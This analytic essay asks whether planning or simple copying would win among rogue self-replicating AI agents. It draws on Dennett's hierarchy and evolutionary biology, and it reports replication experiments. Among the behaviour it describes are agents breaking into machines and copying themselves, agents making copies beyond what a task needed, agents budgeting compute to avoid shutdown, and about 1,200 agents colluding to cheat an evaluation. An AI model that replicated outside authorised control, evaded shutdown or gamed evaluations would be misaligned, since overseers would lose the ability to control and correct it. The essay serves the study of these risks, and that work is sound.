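# Does selection favour foresight when planning costs compute?

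## What the question is: copies, compute and looking ahead

An AI agent is a program built around a trained model, usually a large language model, that works through tasks on a computer by itself. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. For several years researchers have tested whether such agents can also set up working copies of themselves on other machines, and many now can in test conditions. A set of agents that ran and copied themselves outside anyone's authorised control would be a *rogue AI population*. Its members might differ in how much they plan, among other things, and the kinds that left more copies would, over time, crowd out the kinds that left fewer. Planning is useful to an agent that people are trying to switch off, but it takes computing power that the agent could have used for other things.

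Take one agent on one rented machine. Its *compute*, meaning the computing power it can use in a given period, is a budget; call it 100 units a day. The agent can spend units on making copies, which means getting hold of another machine, moving the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) onto it and starting the model there. It can spend them on avoiding shutdown, a heading that covers anything from paying its bills to staying out of sight. Or it can plan. Suppose it puts 70 units into copying, 20 into avoiding shutdown and 10 into planning, and then raises planning to 40. The other two jobs now share 60 units where they used to share 90, so the better plans have to get more out of 60 units than the agent used to get out of 90. (A break-even formula gives the exact condition.)

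Conway Research has already built agents that live on such a budget. COAI Research's *Position* describes the group's open-source project, Automaton, whose agents must pay for their own running and can copy themselves. The project's tagline is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." These agents face the same budget constraint as a rogue population would, but Conway Research launched them openly, and the description of what they can do comes from Conway Research itself.

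### Six terms

A *replicator* is anything that makes copies of itself that can also copy themselves. An ordinary computer worm is one example.

*Selection* is the change in a population that occurs when inherited differences affect how many descendants each type leaves. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the few bacteria that can survive it keep dividing while the others die, and their descendants soon make up most of the infection. Nobody chooses the survivors, and the bacteria don't intend the result. Whether copies of rogue AI agents would inherit enough differences for selection to occur is a separate dispute.

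A type's *loss rate* is the share of its copies that operators shut down or cut off, or that run out of resources, in a given period. If a type has 100 copies on Monday and 10 of them are gone a week later, its loss rate is 0.1 a week. Its *growth rate* is the number of new copies per existing copy in that period, minus the loss rate. If the same 100 copies also made 30 new ones that week, the growth rate is 0.3 minus 0.1, or 0.2 a week, and the type has 120 copies the next Monday. Growth rate is the simplest measure of fitness for agents like these. An agent can raise it by making more copies or losing fewer, which is why the budget includes avoiding shutdown.

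*Foresight*, or planning, means working out the likely results of several possible actions and using them to choose one. For example, an agent that needs another server might estimate what each of three offers would cost and how long each would last, then choose between them. A *habit* is a fixed or learned response that an agent carries out without comparing alternatives, such as always taking the first offer on the list. The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked creatures in roughly this way, by whether they try actions out directly in the world or test them in their heads first.

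A *planner* is an agent that spends a notable share of its compute on foresight, and a *simple replicator* is one that copies itself by a fixed routine with little or no foresight. These are two ends of a scale. A simple replicator may run on a very capable model and carry out its routine with great skill, but without comparing possible actions. A model that reasons at length before it acts is not necessarily planning, since it may never weigh one action against another. This makes the experiments harder to interpret, because researchers can switch a model's reasoning on and off much more easily than its foresight.

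### Reaching a goal and leaving descendants

Showing that planning helps an agent reach its goals does not show that lineages that plan leave more descendants, although the two claims are easily confused.

Suppose planners and simple replicators start in equal numbers. The planners rarely fail to make a copy and lose few of them, but they are slow, and their population grows by 20% a week. The simple replicators fail often and lose more copies, but still grow by 30% a week. After 30 weeks, the planners have multiplied more than two-hundredfold but make up only about a twelfth of the total population. Their share falls because selection depends on the difference between the two growth rates, even though both rates are positive and the planners make and keep copies more reliably.

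The two questions can also have different answers because an agent with a goal may see that it does not need more copies. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents a service to run and told them to keep its load within healthy limits. The instructions never mentioned copying, but adding copies of the service relieved the load. Alibaba's Qwen3-32b, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, restored the service in all ten trials in both modes. With reasoning on, it made 38 copies in total and exceeded the number it needed in eight trials. With reasoning off, it made 44 and exceeded the number in all ten. The smaller Qwen3-8b made 27 copies with reasoning and 38 without, though it also completed the task less often with reasoning, in seven trials rather than nine.

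With only ten trials a side, a gap of two trials could be luck, but its direction is still relevant. Zhang and colleagues count the restraint as a point in favour of reasoning, and for anyone who runs a service it is. In a population under selection, the same restraint would mean lower fitness if the surplus copies survived.

### What AI agents can do by December 2026

Early tests measured the steps of copying separately. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in April 2025, covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on new machines, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model from Anthropic, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out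 that RepliBench never tests the whole sequence in one run. An agent that usually succeeds at each step may still rarely complete the sequence. Pan and colleagues did test whole sequences in 2025, and 11 of their 32 systems copied themselves, but the researchers had given the agents access to the target machine in advance.

In the load experiment and a companion one, Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. More than half showed a marked tendency to make more copies than the job required, and a model's ability did not predict whether it would. For example, Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both restored the service every time, but Qwen made 66 copies over ten trials and Claude made 20.

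In the companion experiment, which is closer to a rogue agent's situation, the agent had to keep a service running while an automatic process kept removing copies of it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same Shanghai laboratory, gives the full results. Of the 21 agents tested, 18 made at least one new copy in at least one trial. Only seven ever made the one move that would have kept the service running permanently, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in seven of ten trials. Most of the others kept adding copies in the same place the process was removing them from.

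That is some evidence against copying without strategy, but the experimenters built the task so that plain copying would fail, and it might do better in a real environment. Reasoning did not help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the lasting move in four trials with extended reasoning on and seven with it off, and Qwen3-32b made it once with reasoning off and never with it on. (Zhang and colleagues print the two Qwen3-32b rows the other way round, but the risk scores beside them fit only the order that Liu and colleagues give.) All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, which matters a lot given what came next.

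In May 2026 Air and colleagues published the first test in which agents had to break into a machine and leave a working copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests, and excluded runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Released | Working copies / runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 6 / 37 | 16% |
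| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open weights | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 16 / 48 | 33% |

Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Strictly speaking, the Claude and GPT agents installed copies of Qwen rather than replicating themselves, because they could not reach their own weights on their makers' servers. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the smaller one needs only a single data-centre processor, which rents for one to two dollars an hour.

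The copies could also copy themselves. In one demonstration, a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B led to a chain of three further copies, on machines across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In more systematic trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, a line with one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. Each step had a different target, so the decline does not show that copies get worse with each generation. A replicator can also try more than once. At a 6% success rate, it needs about 16 attempts per copy, which would be fatal to the line if attempts used a lot of resources or attracted attention, but otherwise only a minor obstacle.

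These percentages are not growth rates. The researchers told the agents to copy themselves to a specified machine, which had one easy weakness and no defences. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Most importantly, nobody was trying to remove the copies, so the loss rate was zero by design. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected that the size of the transfers would expose the agent in a monitored company network.

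Smaller models would ease that problem, and Anthropic reported tests of them on 12 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models under 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of spreading across cheap household devices but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger model, and stronger ones completed it in simplified tests. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* describes an experiment in which one model directed another's spread across a closed network, reaching all eight available machines in four of five tests. Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it expected them to be slow. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet,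 warns Anthropic* reports that the company also called such "slow replicators" a bellwether for faster and more aggressive ones. Outside experts were divided over the warning. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it, while Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is.

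As far as public reporting shows, no self-sustaining rogue AI population existed in early December 2026. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that break-ins and break-outs by AI agents had already happened but full escape had not. The nearest event was probably in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments worked together, without permission, to cheat on an evaluation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). However, selection needs agents to reproduce, not just coordinate.

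Criminals now let AI agents run whole stages of real attacks, but people set up the agents in the cases that Google's analysts describe in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The analysts also describe a case that gives a rough idea of how quickly stolen compute might be lost. A network of hijacked machines made millions of calls to AI models on somebody else's account and lost access after about a day.

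No one has observed planners competing with simple replicators, so the answers are arguments from theory, biology and experiments on parts of the problem. One answer is that planners win because foresight saves more copies than could have been made with the compute it uses. Another is that simple replicators win because they use for copying the compute that planners use for thinking. A third is that neither wins for good, and each does well only until it becomes common or conditions change.

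## Dennett's hierarchy: where actions are tested

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) ranked creatures by where they test their actions. He called this ranking the Tower of Generate-and-Test and returned to it a year later in *Kinds of Minds*.

### Generate and test

Generate-and-test is a way of solving problems in which a generator produces candidates and a tester keeps some and rejects the rest. Someone with fifty unlabelled keys can open a door this way, by picking one key after another and testing each in the lock, without knowing how locks work. Natural selection has the same structure, since mutation produces variants regardless of whether they help, and survival filters them. So does the Law of Effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated in 1905. It holds that animals repeat actions that brought a reward and drop those that did not.

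In "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", a mid-1970s essay reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett argues that all genuine learning must use generate-and-test at some level. A system that learns ends up with a new design, and the information that distinguishes this design from all the others must come from somewhere. If a programmer supplied all of it, the programmer did the designing and the system learned nothing. If the old design already fixed the new one, the system was only running its course, like a caterpillar turning into a butterfly, and the real design work happened earlier. Otherwise the old design left the outcome partly open, and something arbitrary filled the gap, either a random event inside the system or whatever happened to come in from outside. This arbitrary source acts as the generator, and for the result to be better than chance, the old design must act as the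 tester, using information it already has to reject bad contributions.

Dennett's hierarchy is appealing partly because it explains intelligence without assuming any. It starts from blind variation and mechanical sorting, neither of which requires intelligence. A theory that explains a clever bird by a clever decision-maker inside the bird leaves the decision-maker's cleverness unexplained.

Dennett himself calls the argument sketchy, and I-told-you-so cases such as Pavlov's dog put pressure on it.

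In classical conditioning, a dog learns that a bell comes before food, but it never tries out a range of responses and discards the failures. Dennett could count the bell as an arbitrary input that the dog's existing design selected, but then almost any learning from experience would count as selection, and his claim would be much weaker. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith treats classical conditioning as a real exception. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), he accepts that natural selection built the mechanism but holds that the mechanism itself does not work by selection. This leaves Dennett with the more modest claim that some process of selection lies behind every adaptive improvement, perhaps a long way back.

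### The four creatures

Suppose a storm carries some animals to an island with two unfamiliar berries. The white ones are nourishing and the black ones are poisonous.

Dennett calls animals whose genes fix their behaviour *Darwinian creatures*. Some of the newcomers inherit a taste for white berries and others a taste for black ones, which are poisonous. An inherited taste is tested when the animal eats, and those that prefer black berries die. No individual learns anything, but after some generations nearly all the animals eat white berries.

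*Skinnerian creatures*, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, vary their actions within a lifetime. One that eats a black berry and vomits avoids black berries from then on. If it eats a white one and feels well, it eats more of them. Inherited reactions such as nausea and pleasure now do part of the testing that death did before, so the creature can survive a mistake and learn from it, unless the first dose kills it. These reactions can also mislead, since the creature would keep eating a sweet poison that took a week to act.

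*Popperian creatures* try out actions in their heads. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this ability lets our hypotheses die in our stead. A Popperian animal might notice dead beetles under the black bush, work out what eating the berries would probably do, and walk on. It varies imagined actions and tests them against what Dennett calls an *inner environment*, a body of information about the outside world. This need not be a miniature replica; as Dennett points out, the little stove in your head does not burn the little finger in your head. But the information has to be good enough that most of the actions that pass the test would work.

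A failed trial in the inner environment uses only some computation and a little time. But if the inner environment is wrong, the animal may eat poison it predicted was safe, or go hungry because it rejects good food. In the 1978 essay, Dennett supposes that some of the first inner environments made bad behaviour more likely, some made no difference, and a few happened to help.

With inner testing, an animal can also find moves that bring no immediate gain but make a good later move possible. Dennett quotes the computer scientist John Holland, who calls these "stage-setting" moves. For example, an animal might move its nest nearer the white bushes before winter. An animal that learns only from rewards would have trouble discovering this move, because it brings no reward itself.

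*Gregorian creatures* borrow tools for thinking from the culture around them. They are named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also makes its user more intelligent. Dennett thinks words do the same for thought. On the island, a Gregorian creature hears that the black berries are deadly, or learns a recipe that removes the poison. The recipe gives it an option it would never have thought of, and other people can point out flaws in its plans before it acts. Someone else went through the failed trials, perhaps generations ago. The learner still has to spend time listening, and the advice may be wrong or out of date. Dennett puts science at the top of the hierarchy because scientists make their mistakes in public so that others can help correct them.

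### Paying in lives or in computation

A Darwinian lineage loses members to its errors, while a Popperian one uses computation to avoid them, though its model can be wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 100 animals would eat the black berries and die, and that an inner model prevents nine in ten of these mistakes. Two animals now die instead of 20. Whether selection favours the model depends on how much the 18 lives matter to the lineage compared with the food that 100 brains use up. The lives matter a great deal for an animal that bears one calf every few years, but hardly at all for a bacterium that divides every half hour. Losing a copy of a rogue AI agent could be close to either case, depending on how hard it is to make another.

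Dennett also describes when a creature can do without a model. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he contrasts two ways to design a control system. Under the "need to know" principle, which he takes from espionage, each part gets only the information it needs for its own job. Under the "commando team" principle, each part gets as much information as possible about the whole mission, so that the team can improvise. He thinks birds build nests on the "need to know" principle, and that it works extremely well as long as the environment stays regular enough to design for in advance.

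Beavers show how such a bet can fail. They hate the sound of running water and look for anything that will stop it, which is useful when a dam leaks. When the researcher Wilsson played them recordings of running water, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dennett thinks chance may determine which of the two designs a lineage ends up with. Once a lineage has a need-to-know design, evolution can only fine-tune that design or build a new layer of control on top.

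The Tower therefore ranks creatures by how they find good actions. It does not show that those on the higher floors leave more descendants. Dennett calls humans the most intelligent species but adds that we may not be the most likely to survive another thousand years. In 1978, however, he predicted that where resources are scarce, animals with a good inner environment would have a distinct survival advantage over merely Skinnerian ones, because they would learn faster and more safely. He does not account for the resources needed to build and run the inner environment. If it needed none, the prediction would be almost trivial, because foresight that is usually right could hardly do harm.

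### Where the ladder stops

Godfrey-Smith asks whether the floors come in order, meaning that every creature with a later ability also has the earlier ones. The lower floors seem to, if a floor for classical conditioning is added between the Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures. Using a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, Godfrey-Smith finds classical conditioning in a very wide range of animals, including a roundworm with 302 neurons. Trial-and-error learning appears in fewer groups, all of which can also learn by classical conditioning. The evidence has gaps, because researchers have not tested every group and seldom publish failures to find learning.

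Dennett's order no longer holds above trial-and-error learning. Honeybees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to sizes they have never seen. They can find their way home as if they had a map, and they show a form of imitation, but they may have no real notion of cause. Octopuses may navigate by a map and imitate others but have little use for abstraction. Godfrey-Smith concludes that these abilities are separate, that animals combine them in different ways, and that foresight may draw on one or several of them. He admits that this separation is hard to prove because it requires showing what animals cannot do. Researchers may find a single innovation behind several of the abilities.

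Social learning is especially hard to place in a hierarchy like Dennett's. He puts culture above inner testing, but stingrays and red-footed tortoises, which have little social life, can learn by imitation. An animal can copy what another has learned by trial and error without having any foresight, and an AI agent could likewise copy a plan without being able to produce one. Godfrey-Smith cites a 1989 model by Alan Rogers in which blind imitators spread among trial-and-error learners because they avoid the burden of learning for themselves. Once imitators are common, they often copy behaviour that no longer suits the environment, and the learners recover. Dennett can partly answer this, since he recognises that other animals imitate and reserves the top level for creatures that use words and other tools to think better, but animals can still benefit from culture without foresight.

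Godfrey-Smith's other objection is that Dennett's standard for Popperian creatures is too low. Dennett includes fish, reptiles, birds and mammals because they use information to sort their options before acting. Godfrey-Smith replies that classical conditioning would meet that standard. A fish may avoid a shadow because shadows have come before danger, without working out what would happen if it swam underneath. The fish has filtered its actions, but real inner testing requires assessing their consequences. Godfrey-Smith thinks that people can do this and that some mammals and birds might.

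The same distinction separates a planner from an agent with good instincts, which never considers the worst options and uses almost no compute to avoid them.

### The crow experiment

New Caledonian crows make their own tools in the wild, so they are good candidates for foresight. Godfrey-Smith introduces the experiment on them with an example in which the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. One animal learns to expect fruit when the wind blows, while another realises that it could shake the branch itself.

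In *Of babies and birds*, Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) gave crows and two-year-old children a version of this problem. They trained the crows on a puzzle box that sometimes gave them food. An animal that understood what caused the box to give food should have been able to tell from this training that a new action would also work. The children produced the new action. The crows did not, although they repeated actions that had already earned them food. The researchers concluded that complex tool use is not sufficient for this ability to evolve.

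In *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015) called that conclusion premature and objected to both the method and the theory behind it. Taylor (2020) has since reviewed what he considers growing evidence that these crows do not reason about causes they cannot observe.

Yet the same species seems able to plan. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* reports that three of four crows changed which object they chose depending on which apparatus they had just watched someone set up for later. The sample was tiny because five of the nine birds failed the initial training. A review, *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, describes another experiment in which crows planned up to three steps ahead, even though the parts of the problem were out of sight of each other. Planning and inventing a causal intervention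 may therefore be separate abilities, which supports Godfrey-Smith's branches. This fits less well with his suggestion that causal understanding leads naturally to foresight, although he allows for other possible routes.

It is often hard to tell a filter from real foresight by watching an animal. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) tested crows that had to raise the water level in a tube to reach floating food. Some threw away useless objects before seeing how those objects affected the water. This could have been a learned aversion, but the crows failed to learn a similar task in which the link between object and reward was arbitrary, so association alone probably does not explain it.

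### How foresight could have evolved

In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck questions how a Skinnerian creature could become a Popperian one on Dennett's account. If the animal does not act, the world cannot correct its prediction, and Dennett does not allow an inner judge. Clatterbuck therefore asks what selects among the outputs of the animal's internal model.

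Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, concedes that he "skimped" on how the transitions between his four creatures could have happened. He calls the creatures caricatures and sketches what might lie between them. He suggests that the simplest Popperian creatures rank their options by feeling, as some possible actions immediately attract or repel them. His extreme case is the Garcia effect, in which a rat that falls ill after eating a food learns from that one experience to avoid it. On the island, such an animal would eat a black berry only once. Dennett calls this a "cheap substitute" for a fuller model, and notes that it is easy to trick because the rat relies so heavily on smell.

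This partly answers Clatterbuck, since reactions that natural selection has already shaped could do the selecting. But an animal reacting to a smell is not assessing consequences. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, Dennett has explained how a better filter could evolve, but not how foresight could evolve from it. His sketch does show that some designs between blind trial and full planning are useful and take little compute.

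### Where AI agents fit

In the 1978 essay, Dennett compares programs with completely fixed procedures to animals that act on instinct. An ordinary computer worm is one such program. Agents built on language models are harder to place because their training and behaviour span several levels of his hierarchy.

In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts human text better. The algorithm calculates a correction from each error instead of trying out variants, so this stage is closer to classical conditioning than to generate-and-test. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well, is Skinnerian. The weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, but it can still run a command, read the error message and try something else. If it predicts the results of three commands and runs the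 one with the best predicted result, it acts as a Popperian creature. Making those predictions uses *test-time compute*, the compute a trained model uses while working on a task.

Language models fit Dennett's order poorly because they start with language, which in his order comes last, to animals that can already test actions in their heads. Before it takes any action, a model has absorbed the written results of a vast number of human trials, so it could avoid the black berries without tasting them or planning. A simple replicator that runs on such a model is therefore very different from a bacterium, because its fixed routine can contain a lot of other people's foresight. The developer paid for the training, and every copy inherits the result. This inherited foresight reduces what a planner can gain by thinking, at least in situations that people have written about.

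What agents inherit helps them less in unfamiliar situations. In the Shanghai laboratory's removal test, for example, each new copy failed to solve the problem but presumably kept the service going a little longer, and a small reward like that can keep a trial-and-error learner repeating a mistake. The lasting solution was a preparatory step, which even longer reasoning did not help agents find.

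According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Dennett spoke, he wanted to divide generate-and-test between AI systems, which would generate candidate solutions, and people, who would evaluate them and choose. He argued that this would extend human abilities while limiting the risks. In a rogue population, no person chooses among the candidates, so a bad action fails either in the agent's own model or when somebody shuts the copy down.

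## The case that selection favours planners

Dennett expected foresight to be an advantage but left out the resources needed to run it. Other writers have given reasons to expect selection to favour foresight despite this demand, though most were writing about human reason, economic behaviour or space colonisation rather than rogue AI. Taken together, they argue that a planner can reach improvements that blind selection misses, and can copy itself as fast as a simple replicator whenever fast copying is best. A planner that cares about the distant future also has a motive to copy itself fast in those cases.

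### Accepting a loss now for a larger gain later

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, describes natural selection as a machine that receives small random mutations and keeps one only if the first organism to carry it leaves more descendants. A population that improves this way climbs to the nearest fitness peak and stays there. It cannot wait by passing up a good mutation that blocks the way to a better one, and it cannot use an indirect strategy by keeping a harmful mutation because a very good one can follow it. People do both, and Elster's simplest example is investment, where someone gives up income now to have more later.

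Biologists call the loss in the middle a *fitness valley*. A rogue agent might face one when it rents servers. Suppose a line of agents pays for servers by the week, spends everything it earns on new copies, and grows by 10% a week. With yearly contracts, which are much cheaper, it could grow by 20% a week, but it would first have to save for four weeks, growing by only 5% a week. A planner that works this out starts saving. After four weeks it has 17% fewer copies than a line that never saved. It catches up in the seventh week, and by week 20 it has more than three times as many copies as the other line.

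Simple replicators could come to do this only through two inherited changes, a habit of saving and a habit of spending the savings on yearly contracts. Agents that save but never buy the contracts keep growing by 5% a week while the others grow by 10%, so the number of savers relative to the others halves about every 15 weeks. Agents with no savings gain nothing from the second habit.

But the savers do not vanish at once, and one of their descendants may pick up the second habit before they do. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, worked out how often this happens. In their model, a population can take one of two paths. One is a single mutation that helps immediately. The other is a harmful mutation followed by a second one, and the pair together is better than the single mutation. Small populations sometimes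 take the harder path because a harmful mutation can spread through them by luck. Medium-sized populations are the "greediest" and nearly always take the easy gain. In very large populations, so many individuals carry the harmful mutation at any time that one of them is likely to acquire the second. For these populations, the probability of taking the harder path is

P = 1 − e^(−2NΓ)

where N is the number of individuals and Γ combines the mutation rates with the sizes of the gains and losses. Suppose the easy mutation raises fitness by 5%, the harmful one lowers it by 5%, the pair raises it by 10%, and each mutation arises in one copy in 10,000. Γ is then about two in a million. A population of 20,000 has an 8% chance of taking the harder path, one of 100,000 has a 34% chance, and one of a million has a 98% chance.

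So blind selection can do some of what Elster thought only foresight could do, provided the population is huge and the valley short. When Ochs and Desai add one more harmful step to each path, the population needed for an even chance in this example rises 500-fold, from about 170,000 to 83 million. If mutations were ten times rarer, the original two-step path would need a population about 70 times larger. That could matter for software, because computers normally copy it without errors. A planner does not need a larger population to look further ahead, but it has to think longer and is more likely to be wrong about the later steps.

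Experiments with self-replicating programs also suggest that blind crossings of fitness valleys are rare but important. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary populations with others in which they had replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or helpful one. The ordinary populations ended up fitter. The researchers then undid the harmful mutations in each population's most successful line, one at a time, to see which had mattered. By Covert's account, 50 populations, each evolving for 45,000 generations, produced only 36 harmful mutations in total that later turned into large gains. Only 11 of those, about one per 200,000 generations, were necessary for further progress.

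Elster claims only that nobody should presume selection will find the best design, and he believes that step-by-step selection produced the human ability to plan. This complicates the case for planners, because it means planning must also bring a net benefit in the short run. AI agents differ slightly because developers built the ability to plan into them, but selection could still remove it.

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) saw this happen to another trait that does harm early and brings benefits later. They found the mutation rate that gave self-replicating programs the highest fitness from about generation 230 onward. Then they let programs with that rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated could not improve any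 further, but they also suffered no harmful mutations, and they drove their rivals extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs.

How long the benefit takes to arrive makes a large difference. In a simpler environment with a valley to cross, programs with the best long-run rate took over in 149 of 250 competitions against programs with a quarter of that rate. When the researchers started one of the better programs on the far side of the valley, its kind took over in 242. In the server example, planners that begin as half the population fall to 45% before they recover, a drop they can easily survive. If they had to save for a year instead of four weeks, they would fall to about 8%, and a few shutdowns could wipe out a line that had started small.

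### Imitating the simple replicator

Another argument for planners is that they can do anything simple replicators can. If copying by a fixed routine is currently the best policy, a planner can work that out and follow the routine, so its best available growth rate is at least as high as a simple replicator's. This argument assumes that the planner chooses correctly and that the ability to choose uses no resources.

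A thought experiment from writing on space colonisation applies the same reasoning to goals. One civilisation wants to fill the stars with happy people, and its neighbour only wants to expand. The first can send out probes just as eagerly and put off creating the happy people until there is nothing left to claim. Its probes need to carry only a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion, or a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. That handicap stays negligible because the reachable universe is finite, whereas in an endless race it would eventually be decisive.

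The civilisations in this story differ only in their goals. Both need probes with advanced AI to navigate and to build more probes, so the tiny handicap comes from adding a goal to a replicator that can already plan. It doesn't measure the resources that planning uses. Even the claim that the goal adds only a tiny handicap is disputed. In the talk *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers ways in which good values might have a built-in disadvantage against "locust-like" values that seek only growth. He questions the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that agents can copy any strategy that works for their rivals, regardless of their own goals.

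The main objection to the imitation argument is that a planner that imitates a simple replicator still uses resources to maintain its ability to plan. Even if this slows its growth only slightly, the effect compounds. If simple replicators grow by 30% a week and imitating planners by 29%, planners that start as half the population make up less than a third of it after 100 weeks and about 9% after 300.

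An agent that could switch its planning off would save most of the compute that planning uses. Suppose the agent with 100 units of compute a day uses 40 of them to plan. If it planned on only one day in 20 and otherwise followed a routine, planning would take an average of 2 units a day. It might use another unit a day to check whether the routine still works, so that it knows when to plan again. The total would be 3 units a day instead of 40. The reasoning modes of current models make such a switch realistic, though the agent would have to judge well when to use it.

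If good planning needs a model with several times as many weights, every copy of a planner has to store, move and load those weights, even on days when it does no planning. This matters little if the rival is a simple replicator that runs on the same model, because it carries the same weights. It matters much more if the rival has shrunk to a small model or an ordinary program. Such rivals are plausible, since the smaller Qwen model did better in the tests by Air and colleagues.

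### Copying as a means to other ends

A planner that can copy itself quickly still needs a reason to, and a task like the one in the Shanghai laboratory's load experiment gives it no use for surplus copies. Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) explains why agents with longer-term goals might not hold back from copying themselves. An agent that cares about the world in a thousand years needs resources, descendants and defences now, whatever it plans to do with them later. If it wants a universe full of happy people, for example, it cannot start by making people happy while a rival fills the universe with copies of itself.

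Christiano concludes that natural selection favours patience. He compares this to finance, where patient investors end up with most of the wealth. For example, if two people start with equal savings and earn 10% a year, but one spends half the return while the other reinvests all of it, the second is about ten times richer after 50 years.

Christiano thinks that people's long-term values are mostly altruistic, and he wanted to show that the future will therefore probably be good. His argument is about which values win among agents that already plan, and it needs two conditions. The agents must actually choose their actions by working backwards from distant results, which he says animals do not do, and they must pass their values on intact. Humans cannot pass theirs on intact because each generation forms its own values, but Christiano expects that machine intelligences might. An AI agent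 that copies its own weights comes close to meeting this second condition from the start.

In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether such agents could outcompete short-sighted ones. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could win only through an irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. The reader's worry was that the planners people can actually build may be too inefficient to survive the competition. Among rogue agents, simple replicators might win irreversibly just by filling every machine within reach before the planners' investments paid off, provided they could keep those machines.

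A planner that can beat impatient agents may still not beat simple replicators. Impatient investors fall behind because they spend money that they could have reinvested. A simple replicator puts everything it has into copies, as a perfectly patient agent might, even though it doesn't want anything. A planner therefore has no advantage in patience over a simple replicator, and has to win by judging better when to copy and when to save.

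### When new situations keep arriving

Better judgement helps most in situations where no good routine exists yet. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, the economists Robalino and Robson (2016) proved a result about this for one part of foresight, using what others want to predict what they will do.

In the smallest version of the model, a first mover goes left or right, and a second mover then picks one of two outcomes on that side. Each round matches players at random from large populations and draws the four outcomes at random from a stock that grows by one new outcome at a time. Players know how good each outcome is for themselves but not for anyone else. After each round, the strategy that earned the most becomes more common.

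*Naive* players may play perfectly in games they have met before, but in a new game they consider only their own payoffs. *Sophisticated* players learn from others' choices which outcomes they prefer, and use this to predict what they will do in games nobody has played before. The most successful sophisticated players then pick the move that gives them the best result.

The first mover often can't choose correctly from its own payoffs alone. Suppose going left leads to either its best or its worst outcome, and going right leads to one of the two in between. Going left is correct only if the second mover prefers the first mover's best outcome to the first mover's worst. In Robalino and Robson's example, the chance of that is one half, so any fixed rule is wrong half the time.

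Persistent novelty favours the sophisticated players because there are far more games to learn than preferences. With 100 outcomes in the stock, there are 100 million possible games but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes that a second mover could rank. Robalino and Robson control the pace of novelty with a number, α (alpha). When the stock holds k outcomes, k^α rounds pass before the next one arrives, so new outcomes arrive more slowly when α is higher. If α is 2, players have played at most a million rounds by the time the 101st outcome arrives, and naive players have met at most 1% of the possible games. The hundredth outcome adds 99 new pairs, and sophisticated players have 10,000 rounds to learn them. As the stock grows, the share of games that are familiar shrinks towards zero, while the share of preferences that are known rises towards one.

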